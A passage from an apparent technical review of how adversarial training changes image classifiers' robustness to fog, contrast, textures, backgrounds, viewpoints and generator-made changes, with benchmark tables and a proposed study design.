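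Zhang and Zhu removed either the high or the low frequencies from Caltech-256 images. Without high frequencies, an ℓ∞-trained network still correctly classified 71.1% of the images it had classified correctly before filtering, compared with 15.8% for the standard network and 14.5% for the undertrained one. Without low frequencies, the ℓ∞-trained network did worst, at 3.6%, compared with 16.5% for the standard network and 17.6% for the undertrained one.

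Classifiers can use fine detail that people can hardly see. Yin and colleagues trained and tested networks on ImageNet images stripped of nearly everything except high frequencies. The images looked almost blank, yet accuracy exceeded 50%. Adversarial training discourages networks from using such patterns, which are easily overwritten. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus*, attribute the robustness of adversarially trained networks to their greater focus on low-frequency content.

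Removing high frequencies from the input doesn't make a standard network robust. Yin and colleagues point out that standard networks are vulnerable at almost every frequency, so an attacker can use the ones that remain. Successful attacks on an adversarially trained network are concentrated at low frequencies, as is the content of photographs.

### Fog, contrast and other corruptions

The frequency results suggest that adversarially trained networks should handle pixel noise better than fog or reduced contrast, because noise has a lot of high-frequency content, while fog and reduced contrast mainly change low frequencies. Yin and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 corruptions to CIFAR-10 test images at five levels of severity. The table shows some of their results, averaged over the levels. The last two columns show how many percentage points of accuracy each network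 lost compared with clean images.

| Corruption | Standard, accuracy (%) | Adversarially trained, accuracy (%) | Standard, points lost | Adversarially trained, points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 87.3 | – | – |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.2 | 39.5 | 7.1 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 82.8 | 28.5 | 4.5 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 85.3 | 23.1 | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 80.8 | 80.5 | 15.5 | 6.8 |
| Snow | 85.1 | 82.6 | 11.2 | 4.7 |
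| Brightness | 94.9 | 87.1 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 77.0 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 72.6 | 6.3 | 14.6 |
| Average of all 15 | 77.3 | 81.0 | 19.0 | 6.3 |

The adversarially trained network was more accurate than the standard network on eight of the 15 corruptions and less accurate on seven. On six of those seven, it lost fewer points than the standard network did, and scored lower only because its clean accuracy was lower. Fog was the only corruption that reduced its accuracy by more points than the standard network's.

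The evidence on contrast is harder to interpret, because the size of the penalty seems to depend heavily on which standard network serves as the comparison. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) found a much larger penalty than Yin and colleagues did. At the most severe contrast level, their standard network had 85.7% accuracy and the adversarially trained one 55.3%. Their standard network was more accurate at that level than Yin and colleagues' was on average. Both studies may have used the same adversarially trained network, because Ford and colleagues used Mądry and colleagues' published one, whose clean accuracy matches the figure in the table.

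Zhang and Zhu's saturation test also lowers contrast at levels below 2, by pushing pixel values towards mid-grey. At level 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the standard network kept 56% of its correct answers, compared with 50% for the undertrained network and 47% for the one adversarially trained at ℓ∞ 8/255. On Tiny ImageNet, the adversarially trained network did slightly better than the other two. Overall, the evidence is stronger for a specific weakness to fog than for a weakness to low contrast.

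Two experiments by Yin and colleagues test whether frequency explains these results. In the first, they placed a filter that removes high frequencies in front of a network without adversarial training. This reproduced much of the pattern, raising accuracy on glass blur to 87.7% and lowering it to 81.9% on fog and 69.2% on contrast. In the second, training a network on random noise with the same frequencies as fog lowered its accuracy in the densest fog from 74.3% to 46.3%, so frequency isn't the whole explanation. Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies fairly easily but can't ignore low ones, because they contain most of a photograph's content.

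Other training methods can avoid the trade-off. AutoAugment, which applies a mixture of image transformations during training, raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C to 86%, with 94.6% on fog and 95.3% on contrast. However, it doesn't provide the worst-case protection that adversarial training aims for.

Like fog, shading from a moved lamp changes gradually across an image, so adversarially trained networks might have difficulty with lighting too. But fog also washes out an object's edges, and moving a lamp doesn't, so the fog result is only weak evidence about lighting.

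### Why average scores hide these differences

Moayeri and colleagues found that average accuracy on ImageNet-C fell only in line with clean accuracy. This is compatible with a weakness to fog, because large gains on some corruptions can offset large losses on others in the average.

Whether adversarial training improves overall performance on CIFAR-10-C depends on how the results are averaged. It raised mean accuracy from 77% to 81%, but the benchmark's usual summary score, the mean corruption error, worsened from 100 to 108 (higher is worse). This score divides a network's error rate on each corruption by the standard network's error rate on the same corruption, then averages the ratios. In fog, the error rate rose from 10.0% to 27.4%, a ratio of 2.7. On glass blur, it fell from 43.2% to 19.8%, a ratio of 0.46. The large ratios for fog and brightness outweighed the gains on other corruptions.

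Neither Yin and colleagues nor Ford and colleagues tested an adversarially trained network on ImageNet-C, so their results don't show whether the same gains and losses occur there. The closest evidence comes from a ResNet-50 that Yin and colleagues trained on images with random noise. Its accuracy was 25 points higher than the standard ResNet-50's on Gaussian noise but 10 points lower on fog. Its average accuracy over 12 corruptions was 57.4%, compared with 50.9% for the standard network.

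File compression can also hide gains on ImageNet-C. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on random noise, which raised its accuracy on Gaussian noise from 40.3% to 67.5% when they applied the noise directly. On the benchmark's published JPEG files, the same training raised accuracy only from 36.6% to 40.3%. If compression affects adversarially trained networks similarly, a flat average on the published files could understate their gains on noise.

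### A comparison with the macaque visual cortex

The shift towards low frequencies is also visible inside the networks. In *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022) compared artificial neurons with cells in V1, the first area of the cortex to process visual input. They showed each network small striped patches at ten frequencies, ten orientations and ten phases, and recorded which frequency each artificial neuron responded to most strongly.

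Many neurons in the standard networks preferred the highest frequencies, unlike most macaque cells. Kong and colleagues scored how closely each network's distribution of preferred frequencies matched that of the macaque cells. Adversarial training raised the score from 0.763 to 0.817 for a ResNet-50 with an ℓ2 budget of 3, but only from 0.771 to 0.790 for a ResNet-18 with a tiny ℓ∞ budget of 0.5/255.

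The standard deviations across repeated experiments were 0.03 to 0.04, so the ResNet-18 result is weak evidence by itself. The larger change in the ResNet-50 is at least in the direction expected from the frequency tests. The adversarially trained networks still had many neurons that responded most strongly to high frequencies, so adversarial training reduced the use of fine detail but did not eliminate it.

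### Changes made with an image generator

Wave patterns and artificial fog are fairly crude changes. *Investigating Distributional Robustness* (Dunn, Hanu and colleagues, 2020) used a generator called BigGAN to change meaningful features, such as the shape, position, colour and texture of objects. BigGAN is a neural network that produces realistic images of ImageNet classes. Its early layers mainly determine coarse features, such as object shapes, and its later layers add finer detail.

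Dunn and colleagues generated an image with BigGAN, then altered the numbers passing between its layers. They gradually allowed larger alterations until the classifier predicted a wrong class they had picked at random. For one picture, the prediction changed from "volcano" to "goldfish" after the alterations darkened the sky, added an eruption and slightly flattened the volcano. A person who didn't know the purpose of the study checked the images, and Dunn and colleagues excluded those that no longer showed the original class.

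The tests used two adversarially trained ResNet-50s, one trained against ℓ2 perturbations and the other against ℓ∞. The table gives the average size of the alteration needed to produce the chosen mistake, so a higher number means greater robustness. The numbers are comparable only within a column.

| Classifier | All layers | First six (coarse) | Middle six | Last six (fine) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
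| ResNet-50, ℓ2-trained | 36 | 33 | 21 | 141 |
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞-trained | 35 | 29 | 22 | 102 |
| ResNet-50, standard | 4.2 | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 |
| EfficientNet-B4, no adversarial training | 36 | 97 | 22 | 24 |

The adversarially trained ResNet-50s withstood fine changes at least 13 times as large as the standard ResNet-50 did, but coarse changes only about a third as large. Adversarial training was therefore harmful only for coarse changes, although Dunn and colleagues describe it as "counterproductive" for semantic changes. When the search could use every layer, the adversarially trained networks were more than eight times as robust as the standard ResNet-50.

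The searches didn't always find the smallest possible change. A search over all layers can make any change that a search over the first six can, so its best result should never be larger. But for the ℓ2-trained network, the average is 36 for all layers and 33 for the first six. The gap between about 30 and 89 is much too large to be explained by imperfect searches.

Dunn and colleagues suggest that a standard network relies mainly on texture, which coarse changes leave largely intact. An adversarially trained network relies more on large-scale features, and some of these may be fragile or misleading. This fits Zhang and Zhu's results. It also fits the evidence on backgrounds, since the generator's early layers can alter the scenery as well as the object. Lower clean accuracy is a less likely explanation, because it should have made the networks easier to fool with fine changes too.

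On MNIST, adversarial training neither improved nor reduced robustness to coarse changes. Dunn and colleagues think this is because changes to pixels and changes to meaning are much less distinct in small, simple images.

### Changes that should alter the answer

A classifier can also fail by giving the same answer when the correct answer has changed, which is called excessive invariance. Adversarial training can encourage this because it treats the original label as correct for every image within the perturbation budget.

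Suppose someone adds a faint stroke to the top of a handwritten 1, so that people read it as a 7. If the stroke raises each pixel value by no more than 0.3, the new image lies within the usual ℓ∞ budget for MNIST. A network that perfectly met its training objective would still classify the image as a 1. That answer would be wrong, but it would count as robust under the threat model.

In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) looked for such images in MNIST. For each digit, they found the most similar training image of another class, after allowing small rotations, shifts and changes of size. They copied only the differences that seemed to matter onto the original digit. In one version, they changed as few pixels as possible, about 26 of 784 on average. In another, they could change every pixel by up to 0.3.

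Jacobsen and colleagues made 100 images with each method and showed them to 40 people. The few-pixel method changed the digit people saw in 55 of its images, and the other method did so in 21. The researchers then checked how often each network's answer matched the new digit.

On the 55 few-pixel images, the standard network matched people 54% of the time, the ℓ∞-trained network 56%, and the ℓ2-trained network only 27%. On the other 21 images, the standard and ℓ∞-trained networks were always wrong, and the ℓ2-trained network was right once. So the paper's general claim that robust classifiers are more vulnerable to this problem holds for some of its networks but not all. The few-pixel changes also fell outside the threat models of both adversarially trained networks.

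The problem is less clear for photographs. In an ImageNet picture shown by Jacobsen and colleagues, removing a tennis ball from beside a strawberry changes the image by an ℓ2 distance of 23.2. That is slightly less than the distance for another change that people can barely see, which is 24.3. But both distances are far above the typical training limit of 3, so ordinary adversarial training wouldn't teach a network to ignore the missing ball.

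### Direction and strength of the evidence

The table compares adversarially trained networks with standard ones.

| Change | Effect of adversarial training | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Texture replaced or removed | Better | Good: 18 networks on two image collections, with a control for clean accuracy |
| Extreme saturation | Better | Good: 27 networks on three collections, with the same control |
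| Image pieces shuffled | Worse | Moderate: lower clean accuracy explains part of the loss |
| High-frequency noise | Better | Good: several kinds of test agree, mostly on small images |
| Fog | Worse | Moderate: the loss exceeds the drop in clean accuracy, but the tests used only CIFAR-10 |
| Low contrast | Mixed | Weak: results vary with the comparison network and the image collection |
| Fine changes through a generator | Better | Moderate: two ImageNet networks, with large effects |
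| Coarse changes through a generator | Worse on ImageNet, no clear effect on MNIST | Moderate: two ImageNet networks, with large effects |
| Changes that alter the correct label | Worse for an ℓ2-trained network, about the same for an ℓ∞-trained one | Weak: a small set of handwritten digits |

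## Do the same weaknesses appear across architectures and training recipes?

Every architecture with a direct comparison, including transformers, does worse on unusual viewpoints after adversarial training. Most of that loss accompanies the drop in clean accuracy, but a small part probably doesn't. Evidence that adversarial training increases dependence on backgrounds comes only from CNNs. Few experiments test whether the images that fool one adversarially trained network also fool another.

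### Recurrence and transfer

Two networks can have the same weakness without failing on the same images. If one misclassifies a bus seen from behind and the other misclassifies a chair seen from above, both are weak to changes in viewpoint. This is recurrence, whereas transfer means that the same image fools both networks.

Recurrence matters for choosing a training method. A researcher tests it by comparing adversarially trained and standard networks of several architectures on the same kind of change. Anyone hoping that a second network will catch the first one's mistakes needs to test transfer, by collecting the first network's failures, showing them to the second, and checking whether the second fails more often than it usually does on such images. Sietzen and colleagues tested only recurrence when they moved from Inception-V1 to ResNet-50.

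### Eighteen comparisons on ObjectNet and ImageNet-V

The most useful comparison is *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023), which tested 55 ImageNet networks, 19 of them adversarially trained. The architectures include ResNets, ConvNeXt (a CNN that borrows design ideas from transformers) and three kinds of transformer (ViT, XCiT and Swin). Liu and colleagues trained 12 of the 19 themselves, against ℓ∞ perturbations of 4/255 with three PGD steps per image, and took the others from earlier projects.

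Two of the test sets involve scene changes. ObjectNet varies backgrounds and viewpoints together, while ImageNet-V varies only viewpoints. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first for the standard network and then for the adversarially trained one.

| Architecture | Clean | ObjectNet | ImageNet-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9 → 66.1 | 17.9 → 9.1 | 12.5 → 7.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.2 → 72.4 | 20.0 → 13.0 | 14.8 → 9.4 |
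| ConvNeXt-L | 84.3 → 78.1 | 27.1 → 17.7 | 22.0 → 12.8 |
| ViT-B | 75.8 → 73.4 | 13.2 → 12.7 | 13.3 → 9.4 |
| XCiT-L | 83.0 → 75.1 | 23.7 → 13.4 | 17.9 → 10.7 |
| Swin-B | 83.4 → 76.8 | 25.5 → 15.5 | 20.2 → 11.8 |

The pattern holds beyond these six rows. Eighteen of the 19 adversarially trained networks have a standard counterpart trained on the same ImageNet photographs, and each of the 18 scored lower than its counterpart on both test sets.

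ImageNet-V's views target a standard ResNet-50, yet the adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored even lower on them, a result the benchmark's own paper didn't discuss. ImageNet-V has only 100 objects, though, so a few of them could account for a difference of two percentage points. Every network also saw the same objects, so the 18 results in the same direction aren't independent.

### The same comparison at equal clean accuracy

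Liu and colleagues conclude that resisting attacks inherently trades off against coping with natural changes. They didn't compare networks with equal accuracy on clean images, but their results allow a rough comparison of this kind, because a large adversarially trained network can be as accurate on clean images as a smaller or older standard one.

| Adversarially trained | Standard | Clean | ObjectNet | ImageNet-V |
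|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | ResNet-152 | 78.1 / 78.2 | 17.7 / 20.0 | 12.8 / 14.8 |
| ConvNeXt-B | ResNet-101 | 77.1 / 77.3 | 16.5 / 19.1 | 11.5 / 13.6 |
| Swin-S | ResNet-50 | 75.8 / 75.9 | 15.3 / 17.9 | 10.8 / 12.5 |
| Swin-S | ViT-B | 75.8 / 75.8 | 15.3 / 13.2 | 10.8 / 13.3 |
| XCiT-L | ViT-L | 75.1 / 75.2 | 13.4 / 11.2 | 10.7 / 13.4 |
| ResNet-152 | VGG19 | 72.4 / 72.2 | 13.0 / 13.4 | 9.4 / 9.6 |

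Most of the difference between adversarially trained and standard networks disappears when they have the same clean accuracy. Adversarial training lowered ConvNeXt-L's ObjectNet accuracy by 9.4 points, but a standard network with the same clean accuracy scored only 2.3 points higher than the adversarially trained one. Which network scores higher on ObjectNet also depends on the standard network chosen, since adversarially trained transformers beat standard ViTs of equal clean accuracy. On ImageNet-V, the adversarially trained network scored lower in all six pairs, usually by about two points.

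Moayeri and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks have a lower ratio of ObjectNet accuracy to clean accuracy than standard networks. Liu and colleagues' results show that a weak standard network can also have a low ratio. Their standard VGG13 has 69.6% clean accuracy and 10.4% on ObjectNet, a ratio of 0.15, while an adversarially trained Wide ResNet-50 with 70.1% clean accuracy has a ratio of 0.16.

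The matched pairs differ in architecture, which could hide or create an effect. ViT-B is the closest to a match within one architecture, because adversarial training lowered its clean accuracy by only 2.4 points. It lost 0.5 points on ObjectNet but 3.9 on ImageNet-V, almost 30% of its correct answers there. This is probably the best single piece of evidence that adversarial training can harm robustness to viewpoint more than it harms clean accuracy, but it comes from one pair of networks. Other changes to training can have a similar effect, since a ResNet-50 with self-supervised training (learning from unlabelled images) scored only 9.8% on ImageNet-V at 74.6% clean accuracy.

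### Other differences that recur

The shift away from texture also appears in most architectures. Adversarial training raised accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet in 15 of the 18 comparisons. ViT-B, for example, rose from 10.9% to 22.2%. The three exceptions were all XCiT networks, which lost about one percentage point or less. Gains on stylised images and sketches raised the ViTs' average over all ten test sets, even though their ObjectNet and ImageNet-V scores fell.

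Liu and colleagues also looked for the narrowest band of low frequencies each network needed to recognise an image. Adversarially trained ResNets, ViTs, XCiTs and Swins generally needed less high-frequency detail than their standard versions, so reliance on coarse features is not specific to convolutional filters.

### Hundreds of networks on shifted images

*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested 706 robust models, 187 of them already published and the rest trained for the study. The models had to classify images that already differed from the training photographs, such as foggy pictures, after an attacker had altered the pixels within the usual limit.

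On ImageNet, robust accuracy was 27 percentage points lower on the shifted images than on ordinary test images, averaged over networks and shifts. On CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ training, it was 18 points lower. The CIFAR-10 drops were larger in fog (30 points) and under altered contrast (32 points), so the weakness to fog extends well beyond the single network that Yin and colleagues tested.

For most shifts, robust accuracy on the shifted images rises linearly with robust accuracy on ordinary ones, across many architectures and training methods. The slope can be shallow, as in ImageNet fog, where it is about 0.1 and a network that gains 10 points of ordinary robust accuracy gains only about one point in fog. If the overall trend continued, even a network with 100% robust accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs would reach only 43% on the shifted ones.

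Li and colleagues describe this as diminishing returns, since more robust networks lose more percentage points of robust accuracy. However, these networks can keep a slightly larger share of it. In the main comparison, the most robust CIFAR-10 network fell from 70.7% to 44.4%, keeping 63% of its robust accuracy, while the least robust fell from 43.3% to 25.3%, keeping 58%.

These results show that robustness to attacks weakens when the images change, but not whether adversarial training caused the weakness, because standard networks have almost no robust accuracy to lose. ObjectNet is only one of the benchmark's four natural ImageNet shifts, alongside newly collected photographs, unusually hard photographs and artistic renditions, so the average can't isolate the effect of backgrounds or viewpoints.

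### How much the training recipe changes

Adversarially trained networks of the same architecture can respond very differently to perturbations they were not trained on. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, trained ConvNeXts and ViTs against ℓ∞ perturbations of 4/255, then also tested them against ℓ2 attacks, which were not used in training. The figures are accuracies in per cent for a small ConvNeXt. Each of the first four rows includes the changes from the rows above it.

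| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ attack, 4/255 | ℓ2 attack, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights, simple image cropping | 64.0 | 37.1 | 28.9 |
| Start from a finished standard network | 69.4 | 41.6 | 42.4 |
| Add heavy image augmentation | 71.0 | 46.5 | 38.1 |
| Train for 300 epochs instead of 50 | 72.4 | 48.6 | 38.0 |
| Same recipe, different first layers | 72.7 | 49.5 | 48.4 |

The recipe raised ℓ∞ robust accuracy by 11.5 points. Switching from a small ViT to this ConvNeXt under the same recipe changed it by only about five points. The recipe therefore mattered more than this choice of architecture for resistance to the attack used in training.

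The network in the fourth row has a first layer that cuts the image into separate squares of 4 by 4 pixels. The network in the fifth row replaces that layer with two convolutional layers that have overlapping filters. The two networks score almost the same on clean images and under the ℓ∞ attack, but differ by more than ten points under the ℓ2 attack. They could differ just as much when the background changes, and the usual scores wouldn't show it. Singh and colleagues focused on pixel attacks, so their main results don't show whether this happens.

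Starting adversarial training from an already trained standard network also affected robustness, raising the ConvNeXt's ℓ2 robust accuracy by 13.5 points but lowering a small ViT's by one point. The adversarially trained model in Perturber was also fine-tuned from a standard network, so some of its behaviour may be specific to fine-tuning.

### Norm and budget

The choice of norm has the clearest separate effect on how networks use backgrounds, as Moayeri and colleagues' comparison of ℓ2 and ℓ∞ networks showed. It also affects pixel robustness. In *Not So Robust after All*, Garaev, Rasheed and Khan (2024) attacked two CIFAR-10 ResNet-50s, one adversarially trained with each norm. Under an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 0.5, the ℓ2-trained network had 75% accuracy and the ℓ∞-trained network had 66%. Under an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 0.025, the ℓ2-trained network had 54% and the ℓ∞-trained network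 had 68%.

Comparing norms fairly is difficult because their budgets have different units. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If an ℓ∞ attacker changes each by 0.03, the perturbation has an ℓ2 length of 0.03 × √3,072, or about 1.7, which is almost seven times the ℓ2 budget of 0.25 that Garaev and colleagues describe as widely used. A difference between ℓ2 and ℓ∞ networks may therefore reflect the strength of training as well as the norm. Matching the networks by clean accuracy controls for the factor that most affects scene-change scores, but not for the strength of training.

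Clean accuracy closely predicts ObjectNet accuracy across Liu and colleagues' 19 adversarially trained networks, with a correlation of about 0.98. A ResNet-152 variant trained at the much larger ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 fits the same pattern. It scored 65.4% on clean images and 8.0% on ObjectNet, compared with 66.1% and 9.1% for a ResNet-50 trained at 4/255. These two networks show little sign that the larger budget did harm beyond lowering clean accuracy.

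### More training data

Extra training data greatly helps some standard networks handle scene changes. In Liu and colleagues' tests, pre-training on ImageNet-21K, a collection of 14 million images in about 21,000 classes, raised a standard ViT-B's accuracy from 13.2% to 27.4% on ObjectNet and from 13.3% to 19.4% on ImageNet-V. The standard ConvNeXt-L started higher on ObjectNet and gained less, rising from 27.1% to 30.6%.

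It isn't clear that this benefit survives adversarial training. Liu and colleagues started adversarial training from several pre-trained networks and measured clean accuracy and resistance to pixel attacks. Starting from ImageNet-21K weights sped up the training of a Swin-B but left its final robust accuracy almost unchanged, at 57.4% compared with 57.3%. Starting a ViT-B from CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions, lowered robust accuracy from 49.7% to 42.8% and clean accuracy from 74.7% to 69.0%. They suggest that CLIP's image half has to reorganise once training separates it from the text half. This result covers only one way of fine-tuning CLIP, and other methods might preserve more of what it learned.

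*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 vision models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. None had adversarial training. The tests included colour changes, overlaid geometric patterns, artistic renditions, common corruptions and objects pasted onto artificial backgrounds. For each test, the study measured the attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified images that a model misclassified after the change.

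Averaged over all the tests, the rate fell by 3.16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training data. But models with more data also tend to be larger. With both factors in the equation, the fitted rate was

attack success rate = 137.67 − 0.46 · log₁₀(training images) − 12.53 · log₁₀(parameters)

Going from 1.2 million to 22 billion images takes about 4.3 tenfold increases. Over that range, the simple trend predicts an improvement of 13.5 points, while the equation predicts only 2 points for models of equal size. Model size and data rise together in this collection, so the equation can't fully separate their effects, but it gives little support to the idea that more data alone solves the problem.

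The kind of data may matter more for backgrounds. Zimmerli and colleagues tested two versions of BEiTv2, a transformer, one fine-tuned on ImageNet alone and one on ImageNet-21K as well. Their failure rates were similar on plain black backgrounds, at 9.8% and 10.8%, but on smoothly varying random patterns the extra fine-tuning cut the rate from 61.1% to 23.9%. A similar comparison with adversarially trained networks would show whether broader data reduces their dependence on backgrounds.

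Zimmerli and colleagues also fine-tuned three standard ResNet-50s on images covered by geometric patterns. The networks became much more robust to patterns with new shapes, sizes and rotations, but did not become robust to patterns in new colours. They kept 75–77% accuracy on clean images. Li and colleagues likewise found that training CIFAR-10 networks against colour changes, local distortions or several attacks together helped them little more on shifted images than ordinary adversarial training did. Both results suggest that networks learn to handle changes close to those in their training, and that it is hard to predict which changes count as close.

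### Do the same images fool different networks?

Alcorn and colleagues (2019) studied transfer with 3D objects in unusual poses. They started with poses that Inception-V3, a later relative of Perturber's network, misclassified. Of these, 99.9% also fooled AlexNet, an older CNN, and 99.4% fooled a ResNet-50. These rates are weak evidence of transfer because Inception-V3 misclassified about 97% of all possible poses. If the other networks were equally bad, about 97% of its failures would fool them even if their mistakes were unrelated. The same problem affects ViewFool's transfer rates.

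ObjectNet has this problem too. The adversarially trained ConvNeXt-L misclassified 82.3% of the images, so with unrelated mistakes it would still misclassify about 82% of the adversarially trained ResNet-50's failures. A better measure subtracts this baseline:

excess transfer = P(B wrong | A wrong) − P(B wrong)

Transfer tests can compare how often network B misclassifies new views in general with how often it misclassifies the views that fool network A. If those rates are 40% and 70%, the excess is 30 points. But if B misclassifies 97% of new views in general, the excess can't be more than three points, so transfer tests need objects and changes that most networks handle well.

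Pixel attacks transfer best between similar networks. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) reports that, across 306 pairings of 18 ImageNet networks, most adversarial examples transferred only within one family of architectures. Examples made with VGG networks, an early CNN design, were an exception and often fooled networks from other families. Among newer standard networks, Liu and colleagues also found less transfer between CNNs and transformers than within either group. Adversarial training made networks much more resistant to transferred attacks.

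This can't be carried over to scene changes. An attacker computes a pixel perturbation from one network's gradients, so it can depend on the details of that network. A bus seen from behind is unusual for every network trained on photographs of buses from the front, so failures on such images might transfer more widely. Zimmerli and colleagues' tests offer some support. They used geometric patterns that don't depend on any network's gradients, and the same pattern tended to be the most damaging for all members of a model family. This shows that the models share a weakness to a type of pattern, but not that they fail on the same photographs.

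Li and colleagues measured how often pairs of adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks gave the same answer under attack. Pairs that agreed more on ordinary test images also agreed more on a newly collected test set (R² = 0.99) and on noisy images (R² = 0.95), where an R² of 1 would be a perfect fit. But agreement includes cases where both networks are right, so it doesn't measure shared failures. It also doesn't show whether adversarially trained networks resemble one another more than standard ones do.

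### What remains untested

The table shows where published results compare adversarially trained networks with standard ones of the same architecture.

| Scene change | CNNs, ℓ2 | CNNs, ℓ∞ | Transformers, ℓ∞ | Transformers, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New background, same object | Yes | Yes | None known | None known |
| Background and viewpoint together (ObjectNet) | Yes | Yes | Yes | None known |
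| Viewpoint alone | Four objects, no error rates | Yes | Yes | None known |
| Lighting alone | None known | None known | None known | None known |

The most important gap is the lack of ℓ2-trained transformers. ℓ2 training has the clearest link to background dependence, and transformers could use backgrounds differently from CNNs because they relate distant parts of an image from the first layers on.

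### A comparison that could settle the matter

A decisive study could use three architectures: ResNet-50, ConvNeXt and ViT. For each, researchers would train four kinds of network on the same photographs with the same augmentation and starting procedure:

- a standard network with full training;
- a standard network with deliberately limited training;
- an ℓ2-trained network;
- an ℓ∞-trained network.

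They would adjust the limited training and the two budgets until the last three networks had the same clean accuracy. Bunzel finds that the newest adversarially trained models come closer to standard accuracy than early ones did, so the limited network wouldn't have to be very weak. Training each network five times with different random seeds would produce 60 networks. The repeats are essential because even standard ResNet-50s from different sources scored differently on the Backgrounds Challenge.

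In the background test, researchers could use photographs to measure the background gap and check whether accuracy falls more steeply as backgrounds become less typical of the object. With renderings, they could change the background, yaw, camera height and lamp position separately, then in pairs, for at least a hundred objects. They could check whether the rendered results hold for real objects by photographing some on a turntable, with a fixed background and a movable lamp. In every test, the main outcome should be the share of objects that a network recognises in the original scene but misclassifies after the change.

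The viewpoint test would also need a separate GMVFool search for each network. For 60 networks and 100 objects, that would take 300 hours, or about 12 days, on one graphics processor. Training the networks would take far more computing time.

Exact matches in clean accuracy are hard to achieve, so the analysis could also use effective robustness, a measure that Li and colleagues adapted from earlier work:

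effective robustness = accuracy after the change − β(clean accuracy)

Here β is a straight line, fitted to the standard networks, that uses clean accuracy to predict accuracy after the scene change. Suppose the line predicts 60% accuracy on new backgrounds for a network with 75% clean accuracy. If an adversarially trained network with the same clean accuracy scores 54%, its effective robustness is −6 percentage points. The fit should include standard networks with a range of clean accuracies for each architecture, because standard ViTs and ResNets with equal clean accuracy already differ on ObjectNet.

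If the limited standard networks had the same background gaps and viewpoint errors as the adversarially trained ones, lower accuracy would be enough to explain the weaknesses. If only the ℓ2 networks had larger background gaps, and had them in all three architectures, that would strongly support the idea that the ℓ2 budget encourages networks to use the background. If the larger gaps appeared only in ResNets and ConvNeXts, the explanation would have to involve convolution as well.

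The same 60 networks could also show whether failures transfer from one network to another. Researchers would test each network on the images that the others misclassify and measure how far its error rate rises above its usual level. Pairs that differ only in their random seed would provide a baseline for near-identical networks. If the rise between architectures were larger for adversarially trained networks than for equally accurate standard ones, adversarial training would be pushing different architectures towards the same mistakes.
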